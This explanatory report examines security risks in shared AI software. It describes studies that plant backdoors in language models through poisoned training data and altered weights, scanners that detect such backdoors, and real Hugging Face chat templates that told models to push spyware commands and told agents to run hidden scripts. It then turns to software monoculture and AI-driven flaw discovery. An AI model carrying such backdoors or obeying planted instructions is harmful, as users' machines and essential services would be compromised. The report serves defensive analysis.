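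Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. A 0.1% share would have been about 600 times as much poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples.

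Gibberish is easy to notice, and Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple and low-stakes. In a related test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. The team did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned training data could cause a more dangerous behaviour, producing an attacker's command. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into AI agents that run commands. The trigger was a type of folder name that could plausibly occur on the target's computer. For 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, the largest model produced the attacker's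 command in at least one of 32 attempts. The figure for the smallest model was 13.1%.

However, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 1.4%, in a single training run. The finding that 250 documents are enough therefore shouldn't be applied to more complicated behaviour.

Poisoned web pages mainly threaten language models. A model that forecasts electricity demand learns from meter readings and weather data, so an attacker would have to tamper with that data or compromise one of its suppliers.

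### Altered weights

An attacker who can't influence the original training can download an open-weight model, train it a little more and publish the result. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, tried the training step in an experiment. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, ten poisoned examples were enough to make a model reliably write code vulnerable to remote code execution. The work took about an hour and cost under $100.

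Testing a model before use may not reveal such a change. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an experimental backdoor in models that classify images. It stays dormant until a user adapts the model to a new task with a lightweight method called prompt learning. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time in one test, the same as in a clean model. Afterwards it worked close to 99% of the time.

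The researchers ran six published defences on the poisoned models, and most of the models passed as clean. One defence suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too badly for it to be worth using. However, the attacker needs a rough idea of what the user will do with the model. When the researchers guessed badly in one case, the adapted model was almost useless at its real job, which would have alerted the user.

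### Altered code around the weights

A model can also give wrong answers when its weights are exactly as the developer published them. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2025) shows how a dependency can cause this. All the packages in a Python program share the same memory, so any of them can change another's settings. In a simple demonstration, a compromised package changes PyTorch's stored value of pi to 3, and the rest of the program uses the wrong number.

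A more serious attack targets image models, which usually shrink a picture before analysing it. Some shrinking methods use only a few of the original pixels, so an attacker can make a picture that looks like one thing at full size and another after shrinking. Careful developers therefore choose a method that averages all the pixels. A compromised dependency can make the name of the safe method point to an unsafe one, so the developer's code still appears to use the safe method.

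This change doesn't open a network connection or run a system command, the usual signs malware scanners look for. Gao and colleagues demonstrate the idea with short pieces of code but did not attack a working service, so they have no success rates.

They also found that AI packages tend to have more dependencies than other Python packages. Hugging Face's Transformers library had 305, compared with 14 for Requests, a common tool for fetching web pages. The team then used language models to search 549,635 developer discussions from 50 popular AI projects for mentions of supply-chain safeguards. These appeared in 1.4% of PyTorch's discussions and 0.87% of Keras's. The range was similar for popular Linux projects, so AI developers seem no more careless than others, but they have more dependencies to protect.

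*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes sabotage split between two files, a settings file and a wrapper. The wrapper is code that puts a user's question into a template and formats the answer. It contains a hidden marker and changes the model's answer only if both the marker and the wrapper's own text match codes in the settings file. Someone who inspects either file alone is less likely to notice anything wrong.

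The team tested 15 models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the main test of five models, the change got through 91% to 100% of the time without defences and mostly 68% to 82% of the time with them. One of the defences was a digital signature covering the weights but not the wrapper or the settings. Signing all the files would block the attack.

The wrapper acts after the model has answered and would work with almost any model, so the number of models matters less than it seems to. The method also needs a secret key on the machine where the program runs. A dishonest contractor who installs the system could add the key, but an outsider who only publishes files would need another way to get it there.

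### Real incidents

In November 2026, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, all with altered chat templates. A chat template is a small piece of text and logic, supplied with a model, that puts a conversation into the format the model requires.

*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how attackers used five model repositories. In two of them, the template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would install spyware stored at the end of the model file, in a part that model-running software ignores. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script, whose contents are unknown.

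The Hong Kong journalist 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the attackers first published clean models, then changed the templates on November 26, after people had started downloading the models. The repositories had 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed them. Some of these downloads probably came before the change, and the number of infected computers is unknown.

Pillar Security (2025) had warned about poisoned templates 16 months earlier. It found that an attacker could make a model's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Pillar told Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, but both companies considered users responsible for checking models.

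These attackers changed what the models wrote in order to gain control of computers. The ByteDance intern's attack was closer to sabotage of the model itself, but it targeted models still in training. There is no publicly confirmed case of someone poisoning the data or weights of a model that an essential service was using. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model with a backdoor looks normal until the trigger appears.

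### A hypothetical load forecast

Suppose a grid operator uses a model to forecast electricity demand for each of the 8,760 hours in a year. The forecast is usually wrong by 2%. An attacker has given the model a backdoor, so that it forecasts 20% too little when a rare pattern appears in the weather data. The pattern occurs in nine hours a year. The average error is then:

**(8,751 × 2% + 9 × 20%) ÷ 8,760 = 2.02%**

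The backdoor raises the model's average error from 2% to 2.02%, a difference nobody would investigate. A common alternative measure squares the errors first, which gives large ones more weight, but it rises only to about 2.1%. If the operator's test data never contains the pattern that triggers the backdoor, neither measure changes.

On a grid with 10,000 megawatts of demand, a 20% error is 2,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The attacker could choose a pattern that tends to occur in severe cold, when there is little spare capacity. Engineers who looked at the nine worst hours might blame the weather, since forecasts from sound models also do badly in unusual conditions. A simpler forecast from a separate source would give them a better chance of noticing the sabotage, because the two forecasts would suddenly diverge.

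The experiments above show that average scores can hide a backdoor. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean model 58.3%. The experiments used language and image models, so they don't show how easy it would be to plant such a backdoor in a load forecaster.

### What a matching checksum proves

If a downloaded model has the same checksum, or file fingerprint, as the publisher's copy, the two files are almost certainly identical. A user who had recorded the checksums of the clean files on Hugging Face could therefore have noticed the change in November. But the checksums also match if the publisher's copy was already sabotaged.

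With ordinary software, an independent team can sometimes check for this by building the program again from its source code and comparing the results. Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this doesn't work for weights. Training involves a vast number of additions, and graphics processors don't always do them in the same order. The order matters because computers round their results. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three digits:

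- 100 + 0.4 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again.
- 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

Small numerical differences build up over millions of training steps, so two runs with the same data and code produce different weights even without tampering. If a team retrains a model and gets a different checksum, the mismatch doesn't show whether the original was sabotaged.

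An attacker who controls the training machines can get a genuine digital signature for a poisoned model, so a signature doesn't rule out sabotage. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using checksums for the steps that give identical results each time, such as preparing data and converting files. Only the training itself would then depend on trust. Special hardware could record what ran during training, but this doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest models.

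### Tracing a bad model's descendants

When a developer finds a flaw in a software package, package managers can list many of the programs that depend on it. No equivalent exists for models. Developers fine-tune them, merge several into one, or train a small model to imitate a large one. A merged model inherits from all the models used to make it, and nobody can reliably identify those models from its weights.

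Names don't help much either, because people often share compressed copies under the original model's name. Pillar Security counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, many of them uploaded by third parties.

In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it, so nobody could produce a full list of them.

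Even a full list of a model's descendants would not show which ones are dangerous. BadBone's backdoor becomes active when someone adapts the model, while the language-switching backdoor faded with further clean training, so each descendant would need its own test. Companies also have reasons not to publish a model's ancestry, since doing so could reveal trade secrets or expose them to lawsuits over their training data.

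### Detecting a backdoor

In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), researchers describe a scanner that looks for three signs:

- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it and largely ignores the rest of the prompt.
- The model tends to repeat parts of the poisoned examples it learned from, sometimes including the trigger.
- Incomplete versions of the trigger often work too.

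The scanner gets the model to produce text it has memorised, searches that text for possible triggers and ranks them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors always gave the same response. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13.

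Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when a trigger can lead to many different responses, such as various kinds of insecure code. It is also designed for language models, so it would not help with a load forecaster.

The scanner depends on the model outputting its poisoned examples, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 random outputs had anything to do with it. This was a single backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner might have done better because it prompts the model with special markers to draw out memorised text.

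*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. However, an attacker who knows the detection rule can train the model to defeat it.

False alarms are a bigger problem on a large model hub. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a tool that checks small add-ons to image generators. The tool detected 96.55% of the add-ons with backdoors but wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. Suppose a hub has 100,000 add-ons and 100 of them have backdoors. The tool would find about 97 of those and raise nearly 11,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 100 flagged add-ons would have one.

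People can read templates, so altered ones are much easier to find than altered weights. Pillar Security reports that only about 2,600 of the compressed models on Hugging Face had distinct chat templates, few enough for a small team to check by hand. Düzgün has released a free tool, GGUF Radar, that checks a model's template and looks for hidden programs in its file without running the model.

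## When does a shared flaw threaten many services at once?

Hospitals, utilities and banks often run the same software, so one flaw or faulty update can reach many of them at once. Whether their services then stop depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do and how well each organisation copes without the software. Security experts have argued for over 20 years about how dangerous this sharing is, starting with Microsoft Windows.

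### The monoculture argument

In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with a single variety of crop, so one disease can destroy the whole crop. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to software, in 1997, according to Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope*.

The argument became well known through *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases published this report, and much of it is about Microsoft's business practices. Its security argument applies to any dominant product:

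1. An attack can harm a whole society if it disables something irreplaceable, such as air traffic control, or if it spreads from one computer to the next.
2. Irreplaceable systems are few and easy to identify, so a country can concentrate its defences on them.
3. Attacks spread most easily among identical computers, because an exploit that works on one works on the rest.
4. Spare computers protect against random faults, but an attack that disables the first computer will also disable an identical spare.
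5. The remaining protection is to use different kinds of computer, as a farmer plants different crops.

Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. They doubted that patches could solve the problem, partly because operators of critical infrastructure value reliability so highly that they hesitate to change working systems. When the Slammer worm spread across the internet in 2003, the patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months.

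### An example with 100 operators

Suppose 100 operators each have a 2% chance of a serious software failure in a given year. On average two of them fail, whatever software they use. Sharing affects how often many of them fail in the same year:

| What the operators run | At least 20 fail | At least 50 fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated sets of software | About 1 in 80 trillion | Practically never | Practically never |
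| One shared component | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two independent stacks, 50 operators on each | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Five independent stacks, 20 operators on each | 9.6% | 0.008% | About 3 in a billion |

With five stacks, the chance that none fails in a given year is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4%. In the other 9.6% of years, at least one stack fails, and each failed stack causes the 20 operators that use it to fail too. All 100 operators fail only if all five stacks do, and the chance of that is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a billion.

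Diversity therefore makes a total failure much rarer but a partial failure more common. If 80 hospitals can take in the patients of the other 20, five stacks are far safer than one. But if losing 20 power companies would black out the country, five stacks make a blackout almost five times as likely. The limit that Geer and colleagues proposed, shown in the row with two stacks, cuts the chance of a total failure to 1 in 2,500 but doubles the chance that half the operators fail.

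These figures also hold only if the stacks have nothing in common. Suppose all five contain the same library, which has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that disables every operator. The chance that all 100 operators fail is then at least 1%, over three million times higher than 3 in a billion.

AI stacks overlap in this way. An operator who replaced vLLM with SGLang, another inference server, would still depend on PyTorch. For a time, the operator would also have kept the messaging flaw, which SGLang's developers copied from vLLM. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that in their sample of 48 projects, a compromise of one general-purpose component could affect every layer of an AI system. Counting product names therefore overstates how diverse a sector's software is.

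### What diversity costs

Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, debated Geer in 2004. CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, a blog post from a Princeton research centre, reports Charney's argument that Windows computers already differed from each other more than people thought. He also argued that splitting the market between two systems would cost a lot and achieve little, since attackers would learn to attack both. Attacking one might even be enough, he said, because the Slammer worm had caused great disruption by infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet.

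The Slammer worm did most of its damage by flooding networks with traffic, which affected machines it had never infected. Software diversity is a poor defence against that kind of attack. It should work better against malware that erases disks, because a computer that can't run the malware keeps its data.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted part of the criticism. In *Software Monoculture*, he notes that computers with the same operating system still have different settings, firewalls and updates. The Storm worm, for example, infected between one million and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. Schneier also argues that two systems are little better than one, and that one system run by experts is safer than two run by people who know each less well.

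If maintaining five stacks in this example left less expertise for each and raised each stack's yearly chance of failure from 2% to 3%, an average of three operators would fail each year. The chance of losing at least 20 in a year would rise from 9.6% to 14.1%.

Companies in other industries accept the same trade-off. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith points out that airlines standardise their fleets to save on purchasing and maintenance, although a design defect could ground every plane.

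The objection about cost is strongest when one organisation runs several systems. A hospital with two different inference servers has to maintain both, and an intruder may need to break into only the weaker one. If two hospitals each run a different server, neither needs staff who can maintain both. But they lose some of the benefits of a large user community, such as having more people to find and report flaws.

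Sharing can also give small organisations better protection than they could afford alone. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) compares a small firm that stops 75% of attacks with a large provider that stops 99.9%. If the firm would face one attack a year on its own, it is safer with the provider unless the provider faces more than 287 a year, at which point the provider's chance of stopping them all falls below 75%. The calculation counts every successful attack on the provider as a breach of the firm, so it probably understates the benefit of moving to a provider that keeps its customers well separated.

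Operators may be able to keep one product and still gain some diversity. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) favours combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which software makes each copy of a program slightly different. For instance, the operating system can place a program's data at different memory addresses each time the program starts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address usually fails.

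Software diversity would make memory errors like those in llama.cpp harder to exploit. It would not have helped with Ray, which ran strangers' code because it required no login. Coffman and Gearhart (2019) say that nobody can reliably measure how much protection software diversity provides, so an operator can't easily tell whether it is worth the cost.

### From a flaw to a stopped service

The 100-operator example starts with the failure of a service, but most flaws never get that far. For an attacker to stop a service through a flaw in AI software, five conditions have to hold. The table follows 1,000 operators through them, with invented numbers:

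| Condition | Why it might not hold | Operators still at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed component is present | The operator uses other software or a fixed version | 600 |
| The attacker can reach it | It accepts messages only from its own machine | 150 |
| The attacker can exploit it there | The feature with the flaw is switched off | 75 |
| The attacker can get from it to systems that matter | The AI receives data from equipment but has no connection back | 15 |
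| No fallback works | Staff or older software can take over | 5 |

Each condition rules out some operators, so a flaw in a component that 600 operators use stops the service at only five. Halving the share that meets any one condition would halve the number of operators whose service stops.

In practice the conditions are linked. An operator who leaves an AI server open to the internet was probably also careless about connecting it to other systems, so more than five might fail. Fallbacks can also fail together, for example if hospitals plan to send patients to each other.

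An attacker who hijacks an update doesn't need to reach the component or exploit a flaw in it, because the victims' machines install the malicious code themselves. If all 600 operators installed such an update, 40 would lose their service instead of five. The real number would be lower, since some operators always stay on an older version.

There is some data on the first three conditions. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) analysed tens of thousands of applications and adjusted each flaw's severity for its circumstances, such as whether the program was exposed to the internet and how likely attackers were to use the flaw. Only 18% of the critical flaws in dependencies were still critical afterwards. Datadog sells security software, and its customers may not be typical of utilities or hospitals.

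Most serious flaws may be harmless in a given program, but the same analysis found at least one known exploitable flaw in 87% of organisations.

### Four large incidents

Four incidents since 2017 show how differently shared software can fail:

| Incident | Shared software | Open source? | Attack? | Essential services affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Windows | No | Yes | British hospitals |
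| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian tax software and Windows | No | Yes | Ukrainian banks, hospitals and power companies, and global shipping |
| Log4Shell, December 2021 | Log4j | Yes | Yes, many | No significant attacks on critical infrastructure known by July 2022 |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | CrowdStrike's security software for Windows | No | No, a faulty update | Airlines, health care and government agencies |

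WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Geer, Jardine and Leverett describe how it infected about 200,000 devices in more than 100 countries over a weekend and hit Britain's National Health Service particularly hard.

NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, used the same flaw six weeks later. The attackers first hijacked the updates of M.E.Doc, a program many Ukrainian companies used for their tax accounts. Inside a company's network, the malware spread through stolen passwords as well as the Windows flaw, so it could also infect patched machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their data by paying.

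The shipping company Maersk kept copies of its directory of users and computers on about 150 servers. The NotPetya malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The extra copies would have protected Maersk if one server had broken, but they were identical and connected, so the same attack could wipe them together, as in the fourth step of the monoculture argument.

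A faulty update file caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, TechTarget reported. No attacker was involved. The company's security software ran deep inside Windows and received frequent updates on what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often couldn't start up to receive the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

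Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to the danger a component poses, since a rare component used mainly by hospitals and airlines could do more damage than a popular one.

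### Why Log4Shell did less harm than expected

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record their activity. If a recorded message contained a certain kind of reference to an outside address, Log4j could fetch code from that address and run it. An attacker often needed only to type such a reference into a website form and wait for the program to record it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives the most complete account. The board, which the US government set up to study major cyber incidents, traced the flaw to a feature that a volunteer had proposed in 2013. A security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. It became public on December 9, a day before the official fix, and one company saw a surge of scanning within two hours. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare recorded 400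 attempts a second to exploit the flaw.

Log4j's developers had no list of users to warn, and many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained the library. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly 16 years of work for one person.

As of July 2022, the board was nonetheless unaware of any significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it found less exploitation overall than many experts had predicted. This finding is uncertain because many organisations kept no records of such attacks and reporting was mostly voluntary.

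The five conditions may partly explain the difference. Log4Shell easily met the first and often the next two, but it only gave attackers a way in. Stopping a service would usually have taken further work inside each victim's network. WannaCry and NotPetya, by contrast, disabled computers automatically as they spread, and CrowdStrike's file crashed them by accident. The huge effort to install fixes probably also prevented many attacks.

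Of the four cases, only Log4Shell began in open-source software, and it did the least known harm to essential services. The cases show that a closed product can cause a failure across many organisations if enough of them depend on it, but four well-known cases are too few to show that open software is safer.

The Log4j clean-up is unfinished. According to Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), developers downloaded vulnerable versions more than 42 million times in 2025, four years after the fix. That was 13% of all Log4j downloads that year, and the share was between 20% and 45% in some countries. As with LiteLLM, the download count doesn't show how many programs still use the flawed versions.

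Sonatype, which sells tools for managing dependencies, blames old build templates, fixed version numbers and indirect dependencies. Fixed version numbers protected many LiteLLM users from the malicious releases of March 2026, but they also keep old flaws in use. They also leave operators running different versions, which gives a sector some accidental diversity.

### What an AI failure could look like

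The four incidents started in general-purpose software, so they show what could happen with a widely shared AI component, but not how likely it is. The March attack on LiteLLM began like NotPetya, with a hijacked update, but the attackers wanted credentials. Attackers seeking disruption could have put destructive code in the same package, which would have stopped any service that couldn't operate without a machine running LiteLLM.

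A shared model can also make services worse without stopping them. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that ordinary software tends to fail with an error message, while an AI system may keep giving plausible but worse answers. They cite a test in which GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, fell from 84% to 51% accuracy at identifying prime numbers within three months. When a provider changes a model on its own servers, many customers can get worse answers at the same time. An operator who runs a downloaded model avoids such sudden changes.

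Everyone who downloads the same model gets the same mistakes. Suppose 100 electricity suppliers each forecast their customers' demand with a typical error of 10 megawatts. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical total error is 100 megawatts, because the total grows only with the square root of the number of suppliers. If all 100 suppliers use one model that is wrong by 10 megawatts in the same direction for each of them, the total is 1,000 megawatts. The grid operator would have to make up that difference at short notice, even though every supplier's software was still running.

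## How has AI changed the race to find and fix flaws?

A shared flaw becomes dangerous once someone works out how to exploit it, and each operator remains at risk until they install a fix. AI has greatly sped up finding and exploiting flaws. It has done less to speed up repairs, because developers still have to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it.

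### How long a system is exposed

A system is exposed from the day an exploit exists until the day its operator installs the fix. Suppose a water company installs updates every 90 days and has just finished a round when developers publish a new fix. An attacker starts studying the fix that same day to learn what it repairs. The company will be exposed for 30 days if the attacker needs 60 days to write an exploit, and for 89 days if the attacker needs only one.

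Most fixes come out partway between two rounds. If a fix is equally likely to appear on any day, the company's average exposure is 5 days with the slow attacker and 44 with the fast one. The company installs two-thirds of fixes before the slow attacker has an exploit, but almost none before the fast one does.

Updating every 30 days would have protected the company from the slow attacker but left it exposed to the fast one for up to 29 days. If an attacker finds the flaw before the developers fix it, the company is exposed even earlier, and no update schedule can help until there is a fix to install.

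### What AI finds in open-source code

As recently as July 2025, AI models were poor at finding and exploiting software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 models. About half failed to find a known flaw in a short piece of code, and 93% failed the harder of two exploit-writing tasks. All 16 open-source models did badly.

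By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws by itself, and the company held back its release for that reason, according to the American magazine Mother Jones. Anthropic first gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that the programme found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first month.

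Anthropic also used its models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the public count for May 22, which commentators were still citing in June. Anthropic (2026) has since updated it:

| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
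| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three.

Some delay is normal, since researchers usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. But the reports from May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch. Anthropic may not know about every patch, and some flaws may never get one because maintainers can decide that a real bug is harmless in practice.

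Anthropic pays outside security firms to check its models' findings. They had reviewed 6,376 by November and judged 94.2% to be real. The 94.2% includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It doesn't cover the 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported without an outside check.

Most of the projects with published findings are general-purpose software, such as the Linux kernel and the web server nginx, which AI systems depend on as much as other systems do. They include open62541, a library that industrial equipment uses to exchange data, and wolfSSL, an encryption library that eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* says is in billions of devices. The wolfSSL flaw, since patched, could have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

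An unreported flaw becomes a risk once someone else finds it. The security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's records and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so someone else had probably found them too. VulnCheck warns that attackers could also find the flaws Anthropic has yet to report.

### Exploits in hours

An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit to use it, and writing one used to take an expert days or months. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Anthropic's security team reported in June 2026 that Mythos Preview had turned newly published flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at a cost of roughly $2,000 each.

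A test called ExploitBench supports the same conclusion. The security company Bugcrowd and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University gave models 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs a web page's code. Mythos gained full control using 21 of them, with occasional hints from people, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so using two. David Brumley of Bugcrowd cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that results for Chrome may not carry over to other software, such as web applications.

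The water company in the example above now faces the fast attacker, at least if that attacker has access to one of the best models.

### The load on maintainers

Many AI-generated reports are wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, found that only four of 30 flaws a leading model flagged were real, according to Techzine (2026). That is 13%, far below the 94% in Anthropic's reviews. The samples are very different, but the contrast suggests a maintainer's workload depends heavily on who runs the model and whether they check its output first.

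According to Techzine, an unstructured AI-written report takes two to eight hours to process. At that rate, 100 worthless reports would take a project 5 to 20 working weeks. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said the number of security reports had doubled in a year.

Accurate reports also take time to handle. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly because they needed longer to design patches, according to the company's May update, as quoted on longform.social. Anthropic describes the human capacity to check, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck.

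### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is an open-source programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose server language can be identified. Its emergency in October 2026 is the best-documented case so far of the race to find and fix flaws, although PHP isn't AI software.

Both flaws involved the way PHP stops and jumps straight to cleaning up when a request runs out of memory. In CVE-2026-109618, the clean-up treated half-finished data as complete. In CVE-2026-109619, leftovers from one visitor's request could affect the next. An attacker could use these errors to run commands on the server without logging in. Each flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and together they became known as PHP2Shell. The faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*.

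@IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026) summarises a review by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. One of its developers saw signs of the memory problem in 2024, while dealing with the results of a security audit. Nobody knew how an attacker could use it, the proposed repairs risked breaking existing programs, and the security team could not agree on a repair. The foundation has since called this a "structural failure". Its director told Reuters that it has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times).

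On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to run code through the same weakness. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on August 24. Within two weeks, three teams with AI tools had found a problem that had been in the code for 14 years.

Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed. Tom's Hardware says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the flaws, while the security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a person at Calif decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Wiz's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), say the exploit needed a chain of steps at the edge of human ability, and that AI made this much easier.

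The developers took 71 days to produce a fix after Calif reported the flaws, and information about them became public before the release. On October 20, someone posted the flaws' CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026) reports that the post gave the wrong severity score. @IT reports that the developers then moved the release a day earlier, to October 21. Before the release, Calif accidentally published a video of the attack, and the security company Chainguard released software that contained the fix. Attackers could therefore study the fix before most users could install it.

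Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider taking offline any system they couldn't fix at once. Many did. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell, and why did it force websites around the world* (2026) lists services of Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among those taken offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police also took down its website, and that Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

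Large hosting companies fixed their servers quickly. The Czech and Slovak company Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours. OVHcloud's *php2shell* (2026) describes how the French company fixed 5,000 servers that run more than six million websites. Its engineers wrote their own patches for eight old PHP versions that had no official fix.

Other operators were much slower. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) cites a Censys count of 45.7 million vulnerable installations at first and about 29 million some weeks later. Both counts are rough because many servers hide their version, and some operators repaired an old version without changing the version number.

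### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on a decoy server on October 17, four days before the fix. Nobody knows how the attacker learned the details. After the release, Cloudflare counted millions of suspicious requests within a day, but not all of them were necessarily attacks. Webglobe saw thousands of such requests and concluded that most were scans by tools that check whether a server is vulnerable.

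Real attacks followed within days. Decoy servers recorded the first confirmed break-in on October 24. The next day, someone broke into an unpatched server that its owner had set up as a public challenge, with a prize of about $2,000 in Bitcoin. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* (2026) reports that the break-in took about 19 hours. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on October 26.

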